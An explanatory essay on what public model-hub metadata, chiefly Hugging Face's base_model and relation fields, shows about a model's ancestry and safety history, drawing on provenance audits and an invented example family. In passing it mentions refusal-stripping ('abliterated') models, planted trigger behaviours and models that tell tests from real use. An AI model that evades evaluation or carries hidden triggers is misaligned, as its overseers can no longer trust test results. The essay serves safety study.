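# What public model hub metadata reveals about a model's origin and safety

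## What a model hub records about a model

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download trained machine-learning models. The hub shows metadata beside each model, in short structured entries such as its licence, the name of the model it came from, its training datasets and its download count. Many models on a hub are reworked versions of other people's models, and people who download a model usually know nothing about who uploaded it. The metadata is the best record they have, so they use it to work out where a model came from and how risky it might be. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, part of the documentation of the largest hub, gives metadata the more modest purpose of helping users find and use models.

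Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected the records of the public models on Hugging Face in mid-2026 and counted 2,942,466. Users had created 1,145,805 of them in 2025. By the autumn, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, call it the main global platform since 2019 for sharing models with open weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them can run and alter the model.) Other hubs exist, and OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar display of parent models and the models derived from them, but most of the published measurements concern Hugging Face, which its users call the Hub.

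### From a few lines of text to a family tree

Every model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files under version control. It holds the weights, some configuration files and a text file named README.md, which is the model card. The card opens with a block of metadata and continues in ordinary prose. Here is the block for an invented model, Heron-Support, which a small company has made by training somebody else's chat model on customer-service conversations:

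```
---
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-generation
datasets:
- deskhand/support-chats
base_model: northfield/Heron-Chat
---
```

Uploaders name a model's parent in the `base_model` line. The Hub converts this line into a tag, `base_model:finetune:northfield/Heron-Chat`, and shows Heron-Chat as the parent on Heron-Support's page. Visitors to Heron-Chat's page can also find Heron-Support among its fine-tunes. Hugging Face calls this display the model tree. Each uploader states only the link to the model directly above, so the rest of the ancestry depends on what other uploaders wrote on other cards.

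*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw the family trees among 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

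### Four ways to make a derived model

The Hub sorts the links between parent and derived models into four types. The distinction matters later because the operation behind each type affects the weights differently.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes the model's own weights. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found 243,502 fine-tuned models among the links on the Hub on 3 February 2026. The `finetune` label is broad, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) includes under it ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of a model's answers) and distillation. A model gets the same label whether a developer trains it to decline harmful requests or to stop declining them.

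Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, so the new model learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights. An uploader can enter the model whose weights were the starting point as `base_model`, but the documentation offers no separate field for the teacher. Comparing weights does not reveal the teacher either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool that detects ancestry from weight files, treats distillation as out of scope because a method based on weights cannot detect it.

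An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. LoRA, a common kind, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix *W*, giving *W* + *BA*, so the upload needs to contain only *A* and *B*. An adapter can't be used without its parent, so the training software usually writes the parent's name into a configuration file, which Wei and colleagues could use when a model's tags gave no parent. They counted 270,177 adapters, more than any other kind.

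Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with no further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each matrix, *W* = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂. Another, task arithmetic, starts from a common ancestor *B* and adds a scaled portion of each descendant's difference from it, *W* = *B* + λ₁(*W*₁ − *B*) + λ₂(*W*₂ − *B*). Both methods need models of the same shape, and Bin Adil and Aamir observe that the parents of a merge are typically fine-tunes of one shared base. The `base_model` field lists the parents' names but not α or λ, so a 90/10 merge gets the same entry as an even merge of the same parents.

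Wei and colleagues found 14,455 merges, but the label can mislead. One of their examples is Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which their graph shows as a merge of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, and Google's SigLIP 2, an image encoder. Nobody can average these two models because their weights have different shapes. Builders of such systems connect the networks and train the result. Eagle2.5-8B seems to be labeled a merge only because its model card lists two parents.

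Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Of the four operations, it is meant to change the model least. A model with seven billion weights usually takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a quantised copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, that takes up 4.4 gigabytes. They compared samples of the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Wei and colleagues counted 124,908 quantised copies.

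### Who writes each field

The uploader supplies most of the information about a model's origin. For the licence, the uploader either chooses from a menu of common options or enters `other` with the name of a custom licence and a link to its text. The uploader can also list datasets in the `datasets` field, which the Hub then displays as the ones used to train the model. The uploader names the parent model in the `base_model` field. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this field as optional and unverified, and say that the whole record of which models were fine-tuned from which relies almost entirely on the "honor system".

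Many training libraries fill in metadata automatically when they send a model to the Hub, so a line on a card may be a script's default rather than anyone's considered decision. Anyone may also propose a change to a card through a pull request, which the owner can accept or ignore. In *Add `base_model` to let HF make a link between the models* (Aarsen), a Hugging Face employee proposed adding the missing parent model to another organisation's model card, and the owners accepted.

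The Hub's software mostly infers the type of link. Unless the uploader sets `base_model_relation`, the software decides whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy, and it appears to rely heavily on the kinds of file in the repository. In *Update `base_model_relation` to `finetune`*, Aarsen corrected a fine-tune that the Hub had listed as quantised because the repository also held files in ONNX, a format for running models in different software. In bartowski's *Base_model showing up as finetune*, an uploader of quantised models reports the opposite mistake, a quantised copy listed as a fine-tune, and suspects that the file format caused it. The software also fills in some other fields. For models built with Hugging Face's transformers library, it reads the type of task from a configuration file, and the uploader can override the result.

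The Hub computes most of a model's tags from the rest of the metadata block, and uploaders can add any others they like. The `not-for-all-audiences` tag puts a click-through warning in front of the model's page. The uploader alone decides whether to add it.

Unlike `base_model`, which identifies an earlier model, the `new_version` field identifies a model's replacement. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, the developer enters it on the older model's card, where a banner then directs visitors to the newer model. The field doesn't record why the model was replaced, so a developer withdrawing a model over a safety defect would fill it in the same way as one making a routine upgrade.

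A model's owner can store evaluation results in its repository, and anyone else can propose a result by pull request, which the page labels as a community score while the request is open. A "verified" badge requires a cryptographic token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, so it is the only entry in this list with a built-in check. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes the system as a "work in progress". Its example benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, measure knowledge and reasoning, so a verified score on one of them is no evidence about harmful behaviour.

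The platform records the remaining metadata itself. Its servers count downloads from requests for certain files, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, and users add likes. The Hub also records when each repository was created and last changed. Laufer and colleagues point out that Hugging Face began tracking creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date. The 100,576 models that Erfan and colleagues list for 2022 must therefore include the surviving models from all earlier years.

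The commit history keeps every saved change to a repository, with its author and a short message, so it can include revisions that the current page doesn't show. In the commit *docs*, Snider and Virgil changed their model's relation from `quantized` to `finetune`. They wrote that the earlier entry was wrong and that they were correcting it because the Hub uses these fields to rank models in search. But the history begins at upload. If a repository's first commit contains finished weights, there is no record of the training that produced them unless the uploader described it.

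### An invented family of four

The example from here on is the model family that includes Heron-Support. The models and organisations are fictional, and the metadata is what a reasonably conscientious uploader might write in each case.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Metadata the uploader writes |
|---|---|---|
| northfield/Heron-Chat | A laboratory trains a chat model, including training to decline harmful requests | `license: other`, with a link to Northfield's own terms; no `base_model`; no `datasets` |
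| deskhand/Heron-Support | A company fine-tunes Heron-Chat on customer-service conversations | The block shown earlier |
| mixbench/Heron-Duet | A hobbyist merges Heron-Support with quill/Plover-Stories, a story-writing model | `license: apache-2.0`; both parents under `base_model`; the tag `merge` |
| smallbits/Heron-Duet-GGUF | A volunteer quantises Heron-Duet for use on laptops | `license: apache-2.0`; `base_model: mixbench/Heron-Duet`; `base_model_relation: quantized` |

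This family's record is incomplete even though no uploader has lied about a parent. Northfield left `base_model` empty because Heron-Chat has no parent, but the maker of Plover-Stories left it empty out of haste, and the two blanks look the same on the page. Since the merge worked, Plover-Stories must have the same shape as Heron-Support and quite possibly descends from some Heron model, but nobody has recorded that. Northfield's card has two paragraphs about safety training, which none of the later uploaders copied. The licence also changes from Northfield's custom licence in the first row to Apache 2.0 in the second.

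### Four questions inside "safety history"

A person who has just downloaded Heron-Duet-GGUF may want to know its safety history: what safety training it and its ancestors had, what later changed that, what anyone tested, and what they found. The metadata answers some of these questions much better than others.

1. *What does the model descend from?* This is the question `base_model` exists to answer. Three clicks lead from Heron-Duet-GGUF back to Heron-Chat. The other branch stops after two, at Plover-Stories.

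2. *What did somebody do at each step?* The reader learns that the steps were a fine-tune, a merge and a quantisation, and gets the name of one dataset. The proportions of the merge are missing, and so is any sign of whether the customer-service training weakened Heron-Chat's refusals. The four relation types have no value for removing refusals on purpose. Among the trending models on the Hub in autumn 2026 was orcarouter/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-abliterated-GGUF, where "abliterated" is uploaders' slang for exactly that operation. The information is in the name because the uploader chose to put it there.

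3. *What did anyone test, and on which model?* Northfield may have run thousands of harmful requests past Heron-Chat before release. Those results belong to Heron-Chat. If Heron-Duet has a score of its own, it is likely to be for general knowledge.

4. *Is the hazard present now?* No field holds this. It is a fact about how the files on the user's laptop behave, and the direct way to find out is to run those files on harmful requests and read the answers.

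An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. A complete line of descent from a carefully trained model would show only where Heron-Duet-GGUF came from, and the model could still comply with every dangerous request it receives. A tester who didn't know its origin could still measure how often it refuses, and would learn more about the present hazard in an afternoon than from all four cards. It would be harder for that tester to find out whether an ancestor's maker had planted a behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger phrase, and knowing who had handled the weights would help a good deal with that.

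## Three views of what the metadata can establish

Researchers disagree about how much a person who has Heron-Duet-GGUF can learn from those four cards. Some think the links that uploaders declare already make a usable record, despite its gaps. Others reply that the Hub's fields exist to help people find and reuse models, and that safety needs separate documents. A more sceptical group would rather work out a model's origin from its weights and its safety from tests than rely on declarations. Most papers on the subject recommend some of each approach, so researchers differ mainly in which one they trust most.

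### Using the links people already declare

Laufer and colleagues also checked whether the family trees described earlier reflect real relationships between models. If uploaders filled in `base_model` at random, two models in the same tree would have no more in common than two unrelated models. So they compared the models' other metadata, such as licence, task, language and software library.

They treated each model's metadata as a string of text and turned it into a list of numbers, one for each term:

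*v*ᵢ[*k*] = (times term *k* appears in model *i*'s metadata) ÷ (share of all models whose metadata contains *k*)

Dividing by the share makes rare terms count for more. This weighting is called TF-IDF, and search engines have long used versions of it. The resemblance between two models is the cosine similarity of their lists, the same measure Bin Adil and Aamir applied to model weights. Suppose half of all models have the tag `transformers` and one in a hundred has `customer-support`. The tags get values of 2 and 100. Two models with both tags score 1, but if one has only `transformers`, the score falls to 0.02.

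Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tuning links. Merges have more than one parent, which complicates the trees, and adapters and quantised copies seldom have descendants. The trees contained nearly 120 million pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent), too many to compare them all, so the researchers drew samples. Relatives of every kind resembled each other more than random pairs did, and the resemblance weakened with distance in the tree. The pattern held for all three ways of scoring similarity, both on the metadata and on the full text of the model cards.

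Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models resembled each other more than either resembled its parent. Copying with random errors would produce the opposite. If each trait survived copying with probability 0.9, a child would share 90% of its traits with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 81% with each other. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models change in the same directions. For example, their listed languages narrow towards English alone, and their licences become more permissive. The listed task differs on 23% of parent-child links, and nearly all of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

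Shared tags and automatically generated model cards may account for part of this. Every fine-tune of Heron-Chat, including Heron-Support, carries the tag `base_model:finetune:northfield/Heron-Chat`, but Heron-Chat itself does not. Few models have that tag, so it gets a large weight. Unless the researchers removed such tags before comparing models, the tags would make siblings look more similar regardless of what else they had in common. Scripts that generate model cards could have a similar effect. About 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two cards from the same script look alike even when the models differ.

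The result is still decent evidence that the declared links aren't noise. But it concerns descriptions of models, so it isn't evidence of how they behave. The trees also contain only links that somebody declared, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, so resemblance among the models in them can't show how many related models are missing.

The practical argument for the declared record is stronger. When someone finds a flaw in a popular model, a program can use the record to find other models that might share it, a search that would be impractical by hand. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) maps models and datasets on the Hub for purposes like this, with 402,654 entries and 462,524 links between them. Its program starts from one model and collects its children, then their children, until it finds no new ones. From Llama-3.1-8B, a language model released by Meta, it reached 7,544 descendants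 over 25 levels. The program can also run backwards, and it traced 39 levels of ancestry from a model called command-r-1-layer.

Where the structured fields were empty, Rahman and colleagues searched the text of model cards for phrases like "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their map has visible mistakes, such as listing two models, TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0 and open_llama_3b, among the most-used training datasets. Still, a maintainer with an urgent warning to send would much prefer an imperfect list of 7,544 descendants to no list.

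In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tried this kind of tracing on real security warnings. They began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as of January 2026. Some of the warnings concern pickle, a file format that can run hidden code on a user's computer when they load the model. By following `base_model` tags, they found that 136 of the flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned children, 43 of which Protect AI had also flagged.

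The remaining 376 child models have no warning of their own, but there is good reason to check them. One flagged parent, a small sentiment classifier, had 24 children. Only four had switched to a safer file format, and the scanner hadn't examined most of the others. The warning appears only on the parent's page, so a person who downloads a child model may never see it. The Hub could use the declared links to pass the warning on to the child models' pages.

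The links were much less helpful for finding new problems. Nguyen and colleagues report that of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. A search limited to the children of flagged models would have missed nearly all of them. Either the flaws usually enter at a later step, or the scanner fails to detect them in the parents.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that people who release models trace ancestry mainly to comply with the law, while people who reuse them want to judge reliability. Both groups named undocumented base models and information scattered across different sites among the worst obstacles. Defenders of the declared record would conclude only that the base model field is useful and that more uploaders should fill it in.

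### Writing documents for safety

Even a perfectly filled-in `base_model` field would leave out much of what shapes a model's behaviour. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They observe that model cards mostly describe performance, and that the sections on risks are optional and often thin.

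Their main complaint is what they call the "hidden heritage problem", which arises from distillation and from using another model to grade answers during training. Suppose Deskhand had used a rival laboratory's chatbot to write half of its customer-service conversations. Its card would truthfully name Heron-Chat as the parent, but Heron-Support might have picked up the chatbot's way of declining requests, or its blind spots, and nobody could tell from the card.

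Chae and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose heritage in a wider sense, including any model that supplied training examples or feedback. They also ask for what they call alignment provenance, which covers how the model was trained for safety and whether people or another AI system judged its answers. Finally, they ask how the model responded to attempts to misuse it. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content". A more useful card would report how often the model complied when a tester presented a harmful request as role-play or built up to it over several turns, and how the tester measured compliance.

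They put provenance ahead of benchmark scores because they think nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems influenced it. This seems too strong, since a user can learn something from a measured refusal rate even if nobody can explain it. Their reasoning works better for untested situations. A developer who knows that Heron-Support learned from a particular chatbot can look up that chatbot's known weaknesses and test Heron-Support for them first.

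Chae and colleagues propose three documents that fit together: a model card that discloses information, an acceptable use policy that sets rules, and a licence that makes those rules legally binding. A card can disclose that a model gives unreliable medical advice, but it can't forbid a hospital to use the model. A policy can include such a rule, but it generally binds users only if the licence includes the policy, and Chae and colleagues argue that the usual open-source licences leave little room for restrictions on use. When they examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models, they found these pieces often missing or in conflict.

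Chae and colleagues address several objections, including that compulsory disclosure has a poor record. Critics argue that privacy notices and nutrition labels cost a lot and often fail to inform anybody. Chae and colleagues answer that model cards have more expert readers than food labels do. That answer is fairer for a company choosing a model to build on than for a person who runs Heron-Duet-GGUF on a laptop.

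The documents also might not survive being passed from parent to child models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Mixbench could ignore even an excellent safety card from Northfield. Chae and colleagues recognise this loss and suggest that future work examine signed cards and software that carries heritage information forward automatically.

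Another objection is that developers will describe their own models too favourably. Chae and colleagues agree, but argue that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, the policy and the licence have to be consistent. This isn't very convincing, since one developer writes or chooses all three and can leave the same embarrassing fact out of each. They also suggest outside audits, checks by the hosting platform and community benchmarks. These would help more, but they work because someone other than the developer examines the model.

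They accept that a developer will rarely detect a breach, let alone win a lawsuit in another country. For enforcement, they would rely instead on users who report misuse, developers' reputations, and platforms that remove or hide models with a record of misuse.

### Reading the weights and testing the model

The sceptics point out that anyone who has a model's weights can change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to build safeguards that survive such changes. The best of these safeguards lasted only several hundred steps of further training when independent researchers attacked them. An attacker might overcome even a safeguard that lasted thousands of steps in a few minutes, for tens of dollars. A model card that is completely accurate on the day of release can therefore be of little use for judging the copies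 in circulation a month later.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe a developer who tests model *A* and finds that it passes. Other people then turn it into *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. Some of these would have failed, but no mechanism ensures that anybody tests them before people use them. Toh and Jain think the gap between the tested model and the ones in use widens with every generation. Their argument shows that a parent model's test result need not hold for its derivatives, but it doesn't show how often the result fails to hold. The failure rate could easily differ between quantised copies and models trained to stop refusing.

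Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model under tampering. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that sending prompts and reading the answers shows only the least that a determined person could get from the model. To estimate the worst case, a tester has to retrain the model or edit its weights, as an attacker would. Following this advice, Northfield would try to strip the refusals from Heron-Chat before releasing it, then judge the whole range of models that other people might make from it.

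Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture or access to tools. If Deskhand followed that rule, it would test Heron-Support rather than rely on Northfield's results. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases large open-weight models, so at least one developer has endorsed requirements that would cost it money. Z.AI is unusual in doing so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported a test under tampering.

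To determine a model's origin, Casper and colleagues look to methods that infer ancestry from the weights, using comparisons like the one that matched the quantised Mistral-7B to its parent. The file contains the same traces of the parent whether the uploader named it honestly, forgot to name it, or lied about it.

Supporters of both proposals acknowledge serious limits. One is the size of the Hub, which already holds roughly 3.2 million models. Rahman and colleagues counted about 3,843 new models a day in the early summer of 2025. At that rate, comparing every new upload with every existing model would take some 12 billion comparisons a day. A program could quickly dismiss many pairs because their weights have different shapes, but Casper and colleagues still judge that existing methods can't cover the whole platform. They list merged models, distillation and deliberate disguise as further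 unsolved problems.

Tests also have problems. A tampering test's result depends on the attacker's data and settings, and nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes a good result harder to trust.

Because of these limits, even a sceptic can find `base_model` useful. If the uploader of a suspicious model names a parent, a researcher can check the claim with one comparison instead of searching through millions of candidates, as a blank field would require. A false entry is also somewhat helpful, because the comparison can expose it.

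### Where the views part

The case for tracing depends on the accuracy of the chain. Precision is the share of declared links that are true, and someone who wants to hold a parent's developer responsible for a flaw needs it to be high. Recall is the share of true links that uploaders declare, and it matters more to someone sending out a warning, who wants to reach everyone affected. Errors also build up along a chain. If each link were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three links would be entirely right about 86% of the time, and a chain of 25 about 28%.

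People can also agree that a field is accurate but disagree about whether it bears on safety. Chae and colleagues think that the most important facts have no field. A defender of the existing record might answer that a licence, a dataset or a download count gives useful hints about safety, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. The answer may differ from field to field. A dataset's name could reveal that somebody trained a model on harmful instructions, but it is harder to see what a large number of likes would reveal.

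On inheritance, Rahman and colleagues want to trace flaws because a model's children may share them, while Toh and Jain warn that a parent's good test results don't carry over. Both could be right, because hidden code in a file might pass from parent to child while the tendency to refuse harmful requests disappears. The finding that 43 of 419 children were flagged doesn't show how often flaws pass on, because a child without a flag may never have been scanned. Running the same tests on many parents and their children would show how often this happens, if done separately for each kind of risk and each way of making a derived model.

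The views also differ on how much of a model's missing history anyone can recover. The weights of Plover-Stories might well reveal a Heron ancestor, which would fill in its blank field. But analyzing the weights can't supply the results of a test that nobody ran, and it probably won't reveal who judged the answers during safety training. Chae and colleagues ask mostly for information like this, which somebody has to record at the time.

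The remaining dispute is about who should pay to check models. An uploader can name a parent model in seconds, but testing for harmful behaviour takes money and some skill, and a hobbyist who merges two models in an evening is unlikely to supply either. A laboratory could afford to test its own release, but Casper and colleagues note that private companies have little incentive to develop safeguards for open weights. The hosting platform could compare weights for everyone at its own expense. Tse and colleagues want the people who adapt, host and deploy models to set up their own safety processes, and they consider it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harm.

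## How complete and accurate the recorded chain of derivation is

Tracing Heron-Duet-GGUF back to Heron-Chat depends on three uploaders each having named the right parent. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often uploaders do this. They collected metadata for all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025, extracted the declared links and checked a sample by hand.

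About 31% of the models had a declared link to another model, as its parent, its child or both, and these linked models received 88% of all downloads. The 49,648 parent models alone, under 3% of the Hub, received 82% of all downloads.

Chen and colleagues give 540,838 as both the number of declared links and the number of derived models. A merge has at least two parents, so the two numbers can't be equal. Their other totals add up only if 540,838 is the number of derived models, which makes the number of links somewhat higher. Fine-tunes, including adapters, account for 79% of the derived models, quantised copies for 19% and merges for 2%.

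That leaves about 70% of models with no declared parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement of more than 60%, by Horwitz and colleagues, as a sign of how poor the record is. It is weaker evidence than it looks because some of those blanks, like Heron-Chat's, are correct, since Hugging Face asks for `base_model` only "if applicable". Identifying which blanks are gaps requires checking each model's history.

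### A hand check of 378 models

Chen and colleagues did this for text-generation models. They sampled 378 of the 24,686 models that made up the top 10% by downloads. Two of the researchers independently looked up where each model came from, using developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. The first two seldom disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

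| What the metadata contained | What the reviewers concluded | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A declared parent | The link is correct | 172 |
| A declared parent | The link is wrong | 5 |
| No declared parent | The model does derive from another | 79 |
| No declared parent | The model has no parent | 122 |

Precision is 172 ÷ 177, or 97.2%. Recall is 172 ÷ (172 + 79), or 68.5%. Because the sample is small, the true figures for popular text models could plausibly range from 94% to 99% for precision and 63% to 74% for recall. The same audit covered licences and training datasets, which many cards also left out.

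When an uploader names a parent model, the information is usually correct, but a blank field is weak evidence that the model has no parent. Of the 201 models with no declared parent, 39% did have one.

The audit may still overstate how complete and accurate the record is. The reviewers compared the metadata with what developers had published elsewhere, so if a developer had hidden a model's parent everywhere, the reviewers would probably have counted the model as an original. Bin Adil and Aamir describe one such case, Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They add that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills happening to have free time.

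Precision might be a little higher than it looks if only the parent's name matters. All five wrong links were labelled as fine-tunes. The one mislabelled fine-tune that Chen and colleagues describe, mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, is linked to the correct parent, Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B. The uploader had converted the model to another file format without training it, so only the type of link was wrong.

The audit is harder to apply to the other 1.8 million models. Popular models get corrections from other users, and many come from companies with staff to write the cards. A hobbyist's abandoned experiment has neither advantage. But a training script may have filled in the hobbyist's `base_model` line automatically, while a large laboratory may have omitted it when writing its own card.

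Recall for the whole Hub depends on how many obscure models were derived from others, which nobody has measured. In the sample, 47% of models named a parent, compared with 30% on the whole Hub. If two-thirds of all models were derived from others, as in the sample, recall for the whole Hub would be only about 44%. If the share is lower among obscure models, recall would be higher.

A model's metadata may lack the method used to derive it more often than the name of its parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found no "reuse method" (their term for techniques such as fine-tuning and merging) for more than half. Some of those models may have no parent, but the researchers found the gap even in models with many downloads.

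A model card's text can name the parent model even when the metadata field is blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose metadata blocks had been removed from their cards. A simple program listed every model mentioned in the remaining text, and the list included the true parent for 54.3% of the models, nearly always as the first one mentioned. The benchmark needed known answers, so its models presumably all had declared parents. Uploaders who leave the field blank may well write less text too, so the percentage could be lower for their models.

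The configuration file can also include the parent model's name, even for models that aren't adapters. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for the chatbot bigjoedata/rockchatbot, and it contains the name microsoft/DialoGPT-small.

### From single links to whole chains

The audit puts real numbers into the last section's calculation of how errors build up along a chain. If uploaders declare each true link with probability *r*, independently of one another, a chain of *n* links is complete with probability *r*ⁿ. For *r* = 0.685:

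- three links: 0.685³ ≈ 0.32
- six links: 0.685⁶ ≈ 0.10

Heron-Duet-GGUF is three links away from Heron-Chat, and only about a third of real families with that structure would have all three links recorded. Wrong links are a much smaller problem than missing ones. At 97.2% precision, three declared links are all correct about 92% of the time, and six about 84%. A reader who follows a chain to its last recorded model has less reason to doubt the links than to doubt that this model is the original.

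The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because filling in `base_model` is partly a habit. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, the Hugging Face employee julien-c suggested the field to bartowski, the uploader of quantised models mentioned earlier. Bartowski liked the result and promised to include the field from then on. One conversation may have changed the metadata of every model that bartowski uploaded afterwards. Similarly, a library that fills in the field does so for everyone who uses it.

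If the same person made every model in a chain, the links might be either all recorded or all missing. If that were always the case, a chain of any length would be complete 68.5% of the time, which is the highest possible rate when each link has a 68.5% chance of being recorded. The true rate for three-link chains is probably between 32% and 68.5%, and closer to 32% when strangers made the models.

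Chen and colleagues report an average chain length of six links, but most derived models have far fewer than six generations behind them. The researchers counted every path from an original model down to a model with no children, so a model with many merges in its ancestry counts many times in the average. In a family without merges, each childless model lies at the end of exactly one path. A model merged from two parents lies on at least two paths, and on at least four if each parent was also a merge of two. After ten such generations, a single model would lie at the end of 1,024 paths, each ten links long.

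The researchers counted 1,008,871 chains, although their totals imply only 516,374 derived models without children. Nearly half the chains exist only because some models have more than one parent. Merges make up 2.4% of derived models, but merging is the most frequent step in 48.5% of chains. A few heavily merged families have many long paths, which raise the average.

In the four largest families, 99.7% of descendants are recorded as direct children of the original model. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a family of 32,554 models, and 32,497 of them are listed as its direct children. Some uploaders may have named a famous ancestor and left out a step in between. Even so, the 68.5% figure for a single link applies better to most derived models than the 10% figure for six links.

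Two maps of the Hub can differ a great deal, which matters to anyone sending out a warning. Rahman and colleagues found 7,544 descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues, working at about the same time, put 13,725 models in its family. Their map contains more models overall, which may explain part of the difference.

### Forgotten fields and missing categories

Uploaders sometimes forget to record a model's parent. Google's gemma-2b-it is a version of gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, but Chen and colleagues found no link between the two on its card. Google was probably not hiding the connection, since the model's name includes its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face once ran a drive in which volunteers proposed missing metadata by hand.

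Other errors arise because the Hub offers only four link types. None covers conversion to another file format, distillation, or pruning (removing weights or whole layers to make a model smaller). Chen and colleagues blame this for the missing link on Qdrant/bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q, a converted and quantised copy of a text-search model. That seems only partly right, since the uploader could have entered `quantized`. The limited list better explains mislabelled links like the one on mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B.

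It may also explain the longest chain in the data, which runs for 40 steps from Cohere's Command R to command-r-1-layer, whose ancestry Rahman and colleagues also traced. Chen and colleagues count every step as fine-tuning, but the name command-r-1-layer suggests that somebody was removing the model's layers one at a time, which would be pruning.

A wrong label matters for safety because these operations affect a model very differently. Converting a file should leave the model's answers almost unchanged, so a reader could reasonably start from the parent's test results. Fine-tuning can change the answers completely. When Chen and colleagues ran risk tests on parents and their children, the results varied with the type of link. Users will repeat tests needlessly if a converted file is labelled `finetune`, and may skip tests they need if a model that has had further training is labelled `quantized`.

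### Deleted parents

A link that was correct at upload can stop working later. Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of the Hub from 12 March to 2 July 2025. In an average week, 27,311 models appeared and 6,190 disappeared. Most of the latter had no declared relatives, but 127 were parents. These parents had 299 direct children, and their loss left 528 models further down their chains untraceable. At that rate, about one in eight parents would be gone within a year.

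Each card records only one step of the derivation, so deleting a model also hides the earlier origins of models derived from it. Suppose mixbench deletes Heron-Duet. The card for Heron-Duet-GGUF still contains the name `mixbench/Heron-Duet`, but the link is broken. The deleted card listed Heron-Support and Plover-Stories, so a visitor can no longer trace Heron-Duet-GGUF back to Heron-Chat. Deletion affects an adapter more than a quantised copy, because an adapter cannot run without its parent's weights.

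A repository can appear to be missing even when its owner hasn't deleted it. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, outsiders who visit a private repository get a "Repo not found" error. They can't tell from that message whether the model still exists.

### Updates that the link doesn't record

Parent models also change while keeping their names. Chen and colleagues searched commit histories for changes after release, ignoring documentation edits and looking for words such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix" in commit titles. By this test, 145,445 models (8%) changed during the 17 weeks. The share was much higher among parents, at more than a quarter (13,666 models). The method is crude, since it would count a commit titled "fix typo in config" even if the weights stayed the same. But changes to parents would be rare only if most of the matches were wrong.

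Only 1,899 repositories, 0.1% of the total, had an entry in the `new_version` field, which Chen and colleagues call `newer_version`. They take this as evidence that developers update models silently. That is a little unfair to developers, because the field points to a different repository, so someone who replaces the weights in the same repository has nothing to enter. The commit history records the change, but people who built on the old weights have no particular reason to check it.

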